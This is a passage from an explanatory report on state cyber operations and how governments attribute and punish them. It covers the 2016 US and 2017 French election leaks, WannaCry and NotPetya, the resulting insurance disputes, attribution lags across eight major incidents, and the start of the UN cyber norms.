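The leaked emails probably mattered more than the Russian tweets, because ordinary news coverage carried them to people who never saw a Russian account. In her 2018 book *Cyberwar*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued that the emails changed what the press covered and even the questions in the televised debates, and that Russia had probably helped elect Trump. Her argument is reasonable but indirect, since nobody can observe how October 2016 would have gone without the leaks. Officials had no estimate of the harm when they chose penalties that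 December, and there is still no reliable one.

### France in 2017

France dealt with a similar leak the following spring. On the evening of 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of the presidential election, someone posted several gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Minutes before a legal blackout on campaigning began at midnight, the campaign confirmed the theft and said the leakers had mixed fake documents with real ones. The commission that supervises French campaigns asked news organisations not to publish the material, and the major ones largely held back.

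The French had seen what happened in the United States. France's cybersecurity agency had briefed political parties on the danger in 2016, and Macron's staff had planted false documents to waste the hackers' time. The French were also lucky that journalists had only two days to search the leaked files, compared with months in the United States, and that Macron was far enough ahead to win with 66 percent of the vote. So the French result doesn't prove that the same approach would have worked in the United States.

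None of this required naming the culprit. In June 2017 the head of France's cybersecurity agency said his investigators had found no trace of a known Russian group. American prosecutors charged GRU officers over the leak in 2020, and the French government formally blamed the GRU on 29 April 2025, 2,916 days after the leak.

### The counterattack of 2018

The United States became more aggressive after seeing that its warnings had achieved little. In 2018 the Trump administration loosened the rules for military hacking, and Cyber Command, the armed forces' cyber branch, used its new freedom against the Internet Research Agency. Officials told *The Washington Post* in February 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off the company's internet access on 6 November, the day of the midterm elections, and kept it off for about a day afterwards. Cyber Command had earlier messaged individual Russian operatives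 to show that it knew who they were. Trump confirmed the operation against the company in 2020.

A day or two offline could not end the agency's work, and a Russian news site linked to the agency called the attack a failure. The operation may have been more useful as a warning, because it showed that the United States could reach the people responsible. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Russia tried to influence the 2020 election but, unlike in 2016, made no persistent attempt to get into election systems. Cyber Command's operation could have contributed to this difference, but so could better defences or a change of plan in Moscow.

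### What became of the new defences

The designation of election infrastructure as critical infrastructure in January 2017 was the main defensive reform to come directly out of the interference. It gave the states a permanent source of assistance, which from 2018 came from the new Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It set no binding defensive rule. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson promised the states that it meant no federal takeover or regulation, and they received help only if they asked.

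Other bodies formed around it, including the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and a Foreign Malign Influence Center that combined the findings of the intelligence agencies. Newsday describes how the FBI, CISA and the intelligence office shared information on foreign operations. On 10 August 2024, Trump's campaign said that hackers had stolen its documents. The agencies publicly blamed Iran nine days later, and prosecutors charged three Iranians the next month. Blaming Iran was politically easier than the decision in 2016, since the victim was the president's opponent and an accusation could not look self-serving, but the agencies were still much faster than in 2016, when it took 115 days.

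The second Trump administration dismantled much of this system. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi closed the FBI task force, and the Department of Homeland Security put at least seven CISA employees who worked against foreign disinformation on leave, according to the Daily Herald. ProPublica reported that CISA froze its other election work, including security checks of local election offices, and eventually fired or transferred all its election specialists. In March the government cut funding for a centre that had sent free threat warnings to election offices. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the centre now offers limited services to paying members, and that poorer offices cannot afford to join.

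The State Department closed its office against foreign disinformation in April 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, later gutted the Foreign Malign Influence Center, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*. Cyber Command and the NSA normally set up a joint Election Security Group before an election, but in April 2026 the general who leads both told senators he did not know whether it existed yet, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

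The administration said these bodies had exceeded their purpose. In Route Fifty's *Senator warns CISA election security pullback could leave midterms vulnerable* (2026), a department spokesperson accused CISA under President Biden of "censorship, branding, and electioneering" and said the department still supported state and local partners. Gabbard's office said the influence centre duplicated other work. People can fairly dispute whether officials should monitor false claims online, since much of what they monitor is Americans' own speech. But the administration also cut services that checked counties' computers for flaws and warned them about hackers, and that objection doesn't apply to those services.

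The 2027 budget proposal would make deeper cuts, removing all funding for CISA's election security programme, according to a letter published in May by the office of Mark Warner (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The proposal would take another $700 million from CISA as a whole and could mean 900 more layoffs, Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

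Some help returned before the 2026 midterms. CISA held a conference call with state officials 85 days before the vote, one of its first broad efforts to reach them that year (Landers and Adams, PBS). Arizona planned to accept federal help on election day. But some officials thought the renewed support had come too late, and warned that staff cuts had weakened working relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*).

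Russia continued to interfere in US elections. In October 2026, Warner and Jim Himes, his House counterpart, described a classified assessment that Russia was again trying to damage the Democrats and voters' confidence. They said the assessment showed no country trying to hack election systems (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported that the Russian campaign used AI-made videos of celebrities. A 2024 robocall in New Hampshire had used a related technique to imitate Biden's voice.

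In every federal election since 2018, CISA had run a war room, exchanging intelligence with state and local officials and briefing reporters every few hours. The day before the 2026 vote, *The New York Times* reported that the agency would be largely absent (quoted in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

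## What happened after WannaCry and NotPetya?

In 2017 two worms spread around the world, and most of their victims had no part in any dispute with the attackers. Both worms used a tool that American intelligence had built and then lost control of. WannaCry appeared on 12 May and locked computers in English hospitals. NotPetya appeared on 27 June and halted work at a shipping line, a drug maker and thousands of Ukrainian companies.

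### The leaked tool and the unused patch

The tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. It let an attacker run a program on another machine without a password and without anyone clicking on anything, which made it ideal for a worm. The NSA had kept the flaw secret from Microsoft so that it could use it for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then got hold of the tool. Officials later told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

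Anyone with a supported version of Windows had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws like the one it fixed. His criticism was fair, since an earlier warning from the NSA would have given users years instead of weeks. But more time would not have helped everyone, as the hospitals showed.

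### WannaCry in English hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, which audits the UK's public spending, found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It locked 34 of these trusts out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but some shut down their systems as a precaution and others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

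WannaCry forced five NHS trusts to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500 by adding the usual number of follow-ups. At least 139 people with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled. Trusts reported no cases of harm to patients, but nobody had counted the diverted ambulances or the cancelled family-doctor appointments, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no one was harmed.

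NHS Digital, which ran the health service's central computer systems, had emailed trusts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install the patch. It could not order them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack NHS Digital had assessed security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. About 5 percent of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. This included some MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update, although trusts could have disconnected them from the rest of the network.

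Size may have mattered more than bad management in determining which NHS trusts WannaCry infected. Two-thirds of the infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust, and a large network gave the worm more machines to reach. Bad management does not explain much of the difference. Inspectors had rated leadership "inadequate" at 12 percent of the infected trusts and 7 percent of the other NHS organisations, but that 12 percent was only four of 34 trusts.

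The department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it locally. Trusts reported the attack to several different bodies, including the police. Many had lost their email, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. NHS England took charge at 6:45 p.m. and asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch, a check that nobody had made in the previous two months.

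By then luck had limited the damage. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it went ahead only if it got no answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address that evening, which stopped new infections from locking machines. "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky," Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said at a White House briefing.

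### Why NotPetya was not extortion

NotPetya had no kill switch like WannaCry's. It looked like Petya, a genuine ransomware program from 2016, and showed its victims a demand for $300 in bitcoin.

Krasznay's *Case Study* explains that the NotPetya attackers gained control of the server that sent out updates for M.E.Doc, a program many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. An update of 24 April contained a backdoor, a hidden way in, so the attackers had prepared for at least two months before they released NotPetya on 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. Users who installed the updates promptly, as security experts had advised for decades, let the attackers in.

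Once inside a company, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue to infect computers without the patch, and it collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all its computers could therefore still lose most of them.

NotPetya's ransom demand was a disguise. A criminal who wants to be paid again must be able to unlock the files of those who pay, and so must know which key belongs to which victim. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) points out that NotPetya's makers had not designed it to keep track of the keys. Krasznay adds that the contact address given to victims did not work, but this is weaker evidence of intent because the email provider had shut the address down on the first day.

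But a failure to unlock files does not prove that the aim was destruction. Victims of WannaCry who paid did not get their files back either, and governments disagreed about North Korea's motive. Bossert concluded that North Korea had wanted havoc and the money was a side benefit. On the same day, the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017) described the worm as an example of North Korea using its hackers to get around sanctions, which suggests that the aim was money.

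NotPetya's targets suggest that it was meant to harm Ukraine rather than to extort money. An extortionist had no reason to use software that was rare outside Ukraine as the entry point, or to attack on the eve of a Ukrainian national holiday. The security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

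NotPetya's spread outside Ukraine was probably a mistake. In the days after the attack, some researchers doubted that Moscow was responsible because the worm had also hit large Russian companies such as the oil producer Rosneft. Fortune's *Ukraine Blames Russian Security Services for Recent Cyber Attack* (2017) reported a simpler explanation from the security firm ESET, which said the attackers had underestimated how far the worm would travel along the private network connections between foreign companies and their branches and partners in Ukraine.

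### How much NotPetya cost

The usual estimate of the worldwide damage from NotPetya is $10 billion. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior National Security Officials on Treasury Sanctions* (2018), an unnamed official referred to "$10 billion and more of damage across the globe" but did not explain where the number came from. The press secretary's statement that February and the Treasury's announcement on the day of the briefing said only "billions". By 2020 CyberScoop was reporting estimates of "as much as $10 billion", although the official had given that figure as a minimum.

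The figures in company accounts are firmer but much smaller. Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that had reported losses, totaling $1.8 billion. Merck, the American drug maker, lost about $670 million in 2017 from missed sales, repairs and halted production, and temporarily could not fill orders for some vaccines. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost about $300 million. It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while staff handled 80 percent of the usual volume by hand.

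These accounts leave out Ukrainian businesses, which suffered most, as well as governments, hospitals and private companies. The accounts also depend on what each company chose to count, and Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. A worldwide total of several billion dollars is therefore well supported, and $10 billion is plausible. However, the White House has never published a calculation that anyone could check.

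### How the losses reached other companies

Companies that NotPetya never infected also lost money, because their suppliers had stopped working. To measure these losses, Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight infected companies. They then compared those firms' profits with the profits of similar firms that had no link to the eight.

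Their own example is a pair of American companies that make medical equipment and are about the same size. One ships its goods with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which escaped the worm. If the two companies' profits moved together until 2017 and then separated, the stoppage at Maersk is a likely cause. The study applied this comparison to 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018, using the equation

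*profit rate = α + β × (Post × Affected) + firm effect + peer-group effect for that year + error*

The profit rate is a firm's earnings before interest and tax, divided by its total assets. *Post* is 1 in 2017 and 2018 and 0 in earlier years. *Affected* is 1 for customers of a company that was hit and 0 for other firms. A peer group consists of firms in the same country, industry and size class. The coefficient β therefore measures the change in the affected customers' profit rate minus the change in their peers' profit rate.

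Among customers of the companies hit by the attack, profit rates fell by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the median firm's profit rate. Customers with one to four suppliers in the affected company's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The hit companies' own suppliers showed no significant loss, perhaps because they could sell elsewhere. Affected customers spent cash and drew on bank credit at higher interest rates, and they did not cut jobs or investment.

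Within six months, the affected customers had also formed 13 to 15 percent more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable firms had. In 2018, they were more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them.

The study's best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the companies hit directly lost. That figure is much less certain than the finding that customers' profits fell. The paper's published averages reproduce it if the loss equals 1.3 percent of customers' profits, but the regression found that profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3 percent of customers' assets. With the same averages, that would imply an implausible loss of over $100 billion. A few giant firms hold most of the assets, while the regression weights all firms equally. The study is good evidence that the damage spread to customers with few alternatives, but not that they lost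 exactly four times as much as the companies hit directly.

### Blame and penalties

The two worms led to similar official responses, although the accused states were different.

| Response | WannaCry (public 12 May 2017) | NotPetya (public 27 June 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine blames Russia | – | 1 July 2017 (day 4) |
| UK and US formally name the state | 19 December 2017 (day 221) | 15 February 2018 (day 233) |
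| US sanctions | 6 September 2018 (day 482) | 15 March 2018 (day 261) |
| US criminal charges | 6 September 2018 (day 482) | 15 October 2020 (day 1,206) |
| EU sanctions | 30 July 2020 (day 1,175) | 30 July 2020 (day 1,129) |

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, accused its Russian counterparts four days after NotPetya appeared. It said the same hackers had attacked Ukraine's power grid in December 2016. ESET had independently linked the worm to that group a day before the SBU's accusation. The accusation held up, and it was stronger than Estonia's in 2007, which was based on the addresses that traffic came from. The attribution lag for NotPetya is therefore four days. But Ukraine was already in conflict with Russia and its politicians had blamed Moscow at once, so other governments had reason to want their own evidence.

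The UK and US took another 229 days to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* held the Russian military responsible and said the attack had "masqueraded as a criminal enterprise". The White House followed within hours, calling NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Five other countries joined them, which Krasznay describes as the first time several states had made such an accusation together. Russia denied the accusation.

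No victim government accused anyone in the first days after WannaCry. A British minister named North Korea in a radio interview in late October 2017, and formal statements followed in December. When a reporter suggested that the United States had been slow, Bossert replied that the harm from a mistake would have outweighed the benefit of speed. He also admitted that the United States had few ways left to put pressure on North Korea because it had already used almost every available penalty.

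The first penalties for NotPetya added little to earlier ones. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* announced sanctions for both NotPetya and the election interference. The new list included the GRU and six of its officials, but the GRU and four of those officials had been under sanctions since December 2016.

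The later charges named individual hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced an indictment that covered NotPetya, the 2017 leak from Macron's campaign, and attacks on the 2018 Winter Olympics. For WannaCry, prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer they also accused of involvement in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Radio Free Asia's *US Sanctions North Korean Hacker For Sony, WannaCry Cyberattacks* reported that the Treasury sanctioned Park and his employer, Chosun Expo, on the day he was charged.

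The European Union was slower partly because it had no suitable law. It created its cyber sanctions system only in May 2019, according to the EU diplomatic service's statement *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks* (2020). The first list, 14 months later, had six people and three organisations. They included Chosun Expo, sanctioned over WannaCry, and a GRU unit blamed for NotPetya, as Mondaq's *EU Council Sanctions Entities and Individuals Involved in Cyber Attacks* reported.

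### The insurance fight

None of these penalties compensated the victims, so companies turned to their insurers. Merck and Mondelez, an American food company that lost about $180 million, had "all-risk" property insurance, which covers any damage that the policy does not exclude. Both policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike" action by a government or its agents.

Insurers exclude war because it can hit many customers at once. They can pay for a factory fire from the premiums of the factories that did not burn, but not if most of the factories burn in the same week. A worm can also cause losses of this kind, but insurers had written the exclusion with conventional warfare in mind and had not updated it.

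Zurich, Mondelez's insurer, cited the war exclusion in June 2018, less than four months after the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Mondelez sued in Illinois for $100 million. The companies settled during the trial in late October 2022 without disclosing the terms, so the court never ruled on whether NotPetya was an act of war.

Merck's case got further, and in December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled that the exclusion covered only traditional forms of warfare and that Merck could reasonably have expected the insurers to pay. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not extend to an attack on a civilian company's accounting software, whether or not a government was behind it. By then several insurers had settled, and about $700 million of the claim was still in dispute. The remaining insurers settled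 in January 2024, again on undisclosed terms, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

By officially accusing Russia in February 2018, the US government had unintentionally given insurers an argument against paying American companies. An insurer could hardly have proved by itself that Russian officers wrote NotPetya, since much of the evidence was secret. The White House had also tied the worm to the Kremlin's campaign against Ukraine, which made it sound more like an act of war. But the argument failed in the New Jersey courts, which ruled that the culprit's identity did not matter under the old wording.

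Insurers then changed their policy wording. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, announced new requirements for specialised cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. These policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or defend itself. They also had to set out how the insurer and the customer would establish which state was responsible.

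The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, had published model clauses for this in November 2021. Their main test was whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had blamed another state. While that government was deciding, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference and withhold payment. If the government took too long or made no statement, the insurer had to prove with other evidence that a state was responsible. Revised versions in 2023 gave insurers the option of leaving out these attribution provisions.

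Under the 2021 wording, an American victim of NotPetya might have waited 233 days for its government to name the attacker, then lost its claim because of that attribution. The insurer would still have had to show that the attack seriously impaired a state, most likely Ukraine. One of the model clauses also kept some cover for computers outside the impaired country, so two companies with identical damage could have received different payouts if they had bought different versions. A government that knows this has one more reason to hesitate before naming a culprit, since the accusation could cost its own companies their insurance payments. Insurers have a reason to press for an early accusation.

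## How long does public attribution take, and why?

In seven of the eight cases below, a government formally named a culprit. The lag from public disclosure to the first such statement by any government ranged from four to 981 days. The eighth case, Stuxnet, has no formal attribution, although an Iranian official blamed the United States and Israel in 2011. The last column shows how soon a company or an anonymous source implicated the same culprit.

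| Incident | Became public | First formal attribution | Lag (days) | First other accuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 12 July 2010 | None | – | Anonymous experts, day 187 |
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | US, 19 December 2014 | 25 | Anonymous officials, day 23 |
| US election interference | 14 June 2016 | US, 7 October 2016 | 115 | CrowdStrike, day 0 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | UK and US, 19 December 2017 | 221 | Symantec, day 10 |
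| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Ukraine, 1 July 2017 | 4 | ESET, day 3 |
| Olympic Destroyer | 11 February 2018 | UK and US, 19 October 2020 | 981 | Anonymous officials, day 13 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | US, 15 April 2021 | 123 | Anonymous sources, day 0 |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | EU, UK, US and others, 10 May 2022 | 75 | Anonymous officials, day 28 |

Hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published executives' emails, apparently over a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Olympic Destroyer disabled computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network-management software and used it to spy on US government agencies. The attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off tens of thousands of modems as Russia invaded Ukraine. The Viasat count starts with the outage.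 Counting from four days later, when the company first mentioned a suspected cyberattack, would shorten the lag to 71 days.

The figures depend heavily on who counts as an accuser. In April 2011 Gholamreza Jalali, the head of Iran's civil defence organisation, said that an investigation had found the United States and Israel behind Stuxnet. The table doesn't count this because it was one official's accusation, like the Estonian foreign minister's in 2007. Counting it would give Stuxnet a lag of about nine months. NotPetya has a lag of four days because the table counts Ukraine's accusation against Russia, but the British and American governments took 233 days to accuse Russia. If a company's statement were enough, the lag for the 2016 interference would be zero. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant blamed a unit of the Chinese army for years of commercial spying, and American prosecutors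 charged five of the unit's officers 15 months later.

A company can speak sooner than a government partly because it claims less. Symantec linked WannaCry to Lazarus, a hacking group associated with North Korea, but thought the attack looked more like crime than a government campaign. Victim governments can be slow too. France took almost eight years to blame Russia for the leak from Macron's campaign.

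### From evidence to accusation

*Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a volume by American and Chinese scholars, has a chapter on the usual steps in an investigation. Investigators first have to establish that someone caused the problem deliberately. Iran, for example, seems to have first treated its broken centrifuges as ordinary failures. Investigators then look for a motive and an identity, often together, since a likely motive narrows the list of suspects. Finally, officials judge how serious the attack was and decide how to respond.

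Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as reducing uncertainty at three levels: how the intruders got in, what kind of operation they were running, and who was behind it and why. Investigators can answer much of the first question from logs and malicious code. Answering the last usually requires secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages, because code rarely shows who gave the order.

*Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) calls deciding whether to name the attacker publicly "a highly complex process which requires trade-offs". Jon Bateman, in the volume by Levite and colleagues, lists reasons for a government to stay quiet. An accusation may expose the government's spying methods, teach the hackers to hide better, create public pressure for a stronger response than the government wants, or upset negotiations with the accused country on a more important issue.

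Western officials often say that a state was responsible without naming it, even when they are confident which one it was, according to Levite and colleagues. This gives them time to plan a response or complain privately. When they do name a state, they usually feel obliged to publish some evidence and take some action, so they may delay an accusation until sanctions are ready.

### Evidence delays and political delays

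For some incidents, leaks help separate the time spent identifying who was responsible from the time spent deciding what to say and do. If anonymous officials name the culprit to a newspaper, analysts must have reached that conclusion by then, so most of the remaining delay was spent on the second. The division is rough because leakers can overstate the analysts' confidence, and preparing secret evidence for publication also takes time.

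In the Sony case, the attribution leaked on day 23 and the FBI announced it on day 25, so politics added almost no delay. The United States had an unusual advantage because the NSA had already broken into North Korean networks, as *The New York Times* reported in January 2015. It also had little to lose diplomatically. The hackers had threatened cinemas on 16 December and Sony had cancelled the film's release the next day, so staying silent would have been hard to defend. President Obama imposed sanctions on 2 January 2015.

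In the other cases, by contrast, governments appear to have waited weeks or months to make a formal accusation after their intelligence agencies had linked the attack to a state. *The Washington Post* reported 33 days after WannaCry that the NSA had linked the worm to North Korea with moderate confidence, and the formal accusation came 188 days later. According to the same newspaper, the CIA concluded in November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was behind NotPetya, about three months before the White House said so. After the Viasat attack, 47 days passed between the leak and the joint accusation. Some of that time probably went on coordination, because the EU can make such a statement only if all 27 members agree.

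SolarWinds shows two kinds of political delay. On day 5, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in a radio interview that the Russians were clearly responsible. President Trump contradicted him the next day and suggested that it might have been China. On day 23, four US agencies wrote that the intruders were "likely Russian in origin", but did not explicitly blame the Russian government. The Biden administration took office 15 days later. On 15 April, it blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and announced sanctions and expulsions at the same time. Investigators may have gathered stronger evidence in the hundred days between the two statements, but the government also changed and officials prepared the penalties during that time.

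In these cases analysts usually had a reasonable idea of the culprit within weeks, and most of the longer delays came afterwards. The exact organisation can be harder to establish than the country. After an attack on Poland's energy infrastructure in December 2025, the prime minister blamed groups tied to Russian intelligence. Poland's computer emergency response team found similarities to a group that American authorities connect with the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU (Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and colleagues, *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, 2026). More investigation could settle that disagreement, but the government did not need to settle it before blaming Russia.

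Two governments can also handle the same campaign differently. In early 2026, Dutch intelligence agencies publicly blamed Russia for attempts to take over Signal and WhatsApp accounts. The targets apparently included the president of the German parliament and two ministers, but by July Germany had not officially blamed anyone, according to Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*.

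### A planted culprit

Political caution can also keep a state from blaming the wrong country. On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, the Olympic Destroyer malware took down the Games' website and the Wi-Fi in the press centre, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians restored the systems by the next morning. Over the following days, researchers found similarities between the malware and the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

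North Korea was a plausible suspect, and one clue seemed to implicate it. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, listing the components used to build it. The record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in an earlier program by North Korea's Lazarus group. But the security company Kaspersky noticed that the record did not match the rest of the code, which was built with a newer version of the tools. Someone had copied the record from the Lazarus program to frame North Korea. A researcher at another company, FireEye, later connected the attackers to an internet address that hackers had used against US election officials in 2016. That pointed to Russia's GRU. Russia also had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under the Russian flag over doping.

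A government that relied on similarities in the code might have accused North Korea within days, while a North Korean delegation was in South Korea for talks. The Sony case carried a similar risk, because the FBI's public evidence also included similarities to earlier North Korean programs. Some security researchers doubted the FBI and suspected a former Sony employee. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their internet addresses. The FBI's accusation was probably right, but it depended on intelligence that outsiders could not see.

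US officials told *The Washington Post* on 24 February 2018 that Russian military spies had carried out the Olympic Destroyer attack and tried to make it look North Korean. The formal accusation came 968 days later. Doubts about who did it do not easily explain that delay, although prosecutors used some of the time to identify individual officers. The case therefore does not show that governments need years to detect a deception.

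### What larger datasets show

Governments give famous cases unusual attention. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, records many more. *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) reported that 47 percent of the 207 operations EuRepoC added in the last quarter of 2025 had no attribution. The project listed non-state groups or individuals as responsible for 28 percent, state-affiliated groups for 15 percent, and states themselves for 8 percent.

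The unattributed share of incidents was 49 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and about 44 percent in the second. Each quarter had fewer than 200 incidents, so a difference of this size could easily be chance, and later investigations will change the figures. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes a rise in unattributed incidents, but the quarterly figures show no clear trend since then.

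An attribution in this database can be a government's accusation, a company's report or a boast by the hackers. Ransomware gangs often identify themselves because they want to be paid. Private companies identified more than 80 percent of the Chinese attacks recorded in late 2025, and governments mostly did not respond to those attacks. Official accusations come from a small group of countries. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compared four of these countries and counted 109 accusations by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and six by Japan.

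Countries also rarely make joint accusations. Rottinger and colleagues found no joint attribution in 2025 for any specific incident aimed at an EU member, and only five for incidents elsewhere. Each EU country decides for itself whether to make an accusation. In December 2025, Germany blamed Russian military intelligence for an attack on its air traffic control agency 16 months earlier, although news reports had suggested Russian responsibility soon after the attack.

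EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* shows that most attributions come within four months, that some take more than 50 months, and that the average time is falling. The tracker counts from the start of an attack, which may be long before anyone discovers it, so these times are not comparable with the lags in the table. The decline may be partly an artifact of the data, because slow attributions of recent attacks have not happened yet. For example, an attack that began in January 2026 cannot yet have an attribution that took 50 months.

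The same problem affects the eight famous cases. By the start of October 2020, four had led to a formal accusation, after an average of 91 days. Later that month the United States and Britain accused Russia over Olympic Destroyer, and the average rose to 269 days. It rose because it now included a case it had previously left out, not because governments had become slower.

The average lag leaves out incidents that are never attributed. Suppose 56 percent of incidents are attributed. If all incidents are ranked from the fastest attribution to the slowest, with the unattributed ones last, the middle incident is slower than about nine-tenths of the attributed ones. A typical victim therefore waits much longer for attribution than the average lag suggests, and may never get it.

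### The argument over evidence

China is a frequent target of American accusations, and Chinese scholars have objected to how the United States makes them. In the volume by Levite and colleagues, Fan Yang, a law scholar at Xiamen University, complains of "ill-substantiated" accusations. International law has no settled standard of proof for such accusations, and courts have used standards ranging from evidence that merely suggests guilt to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Fan Yang wants accusers to come near "clear and convincing" proof, the second-highest level, and to publish enough evidence for others to check. Fan Yang also proposes that states be required to consult the accused privately, within a time limit, before making an accusation, and that they could be held responsible for errors.

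Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies adds that an accused state cannot cross-examine its accuser. The United States can also obtain data from internet companies on its territory that other countries cannot see. Lu sees a double standard, since the United States conducts cyber espionage itself and never admitted to Stuxnet. Lu's colleague Xu Manshu argues that accusations make compromise harder and do not stop attacks. North Korea, for example, kept hacking after the United States blamed it for the attack on Sony. Xu would rather countries put the effort into better defences.

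Bateman looked for US government accusations that later proved wrong and found none. He argues that leaks and reports by private companies make deliberate falsehoods risky. This offers limited reassurance, because an error could stay hidden if the evidence was secret, and Bateman acknowledges that a definitive check would need classified information. The United States also maintains that international law does not oblige it to disclose evidence. In the volume's conclusion, Levite and colleagues suggest another American reply, that China controls its networks well enough to know whether an accusation is true. That may answer the Chinese government, but a third country would still have no help deciding whom to believe.

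The charge of hypocrisy does not affect whether a particular accusation is true, though it weakens American claims to be defending a rule. Xu's argument about results is harder to judge. In 2015, after the United States had charged Chinese officers and threatened sanctions, China agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials and security companies saw less Chinese spying for a while, and then it returned. Public accusations may have helped cause this temporary change, but the threat of sanctions could have been enough on its own.

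China has since begun to make its own accusations. Lu wrote in 2022 that it had almost never done so, but in April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. China and the United States now both have a reason to want agreed standards of evidence, which *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025) was still calling for in October 2025.

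Private consultation would further delay public attribution, which matters if other potential victims need a warning. But a government could publish the technical details immediately without naming the culprit. In cases like WannaCry, where months passed between the first intelligence assessment and the formal accusation, a consultation of a few weeks need not have delayed the accusation.

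## Did agreed rules and penalties follow?

In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and in 2021 every UN member endorsed them. But the norms are voluntary, and states that broke them have mostly faced diplomatic expulsions, narrow sanctions, and criminal charges against officers who are unlikely to stand trial.

### The UN's eleven norms

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998 by proposing an arms control treaty for cyberspace. The UN later gave the work to Groups of Governmental Experts, small bodies that meet in private and decide by consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six of these groups since 2004, followed by two working groups open to all UN members.

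| Date | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Experts from 15 states | International law applies in cyberspace |
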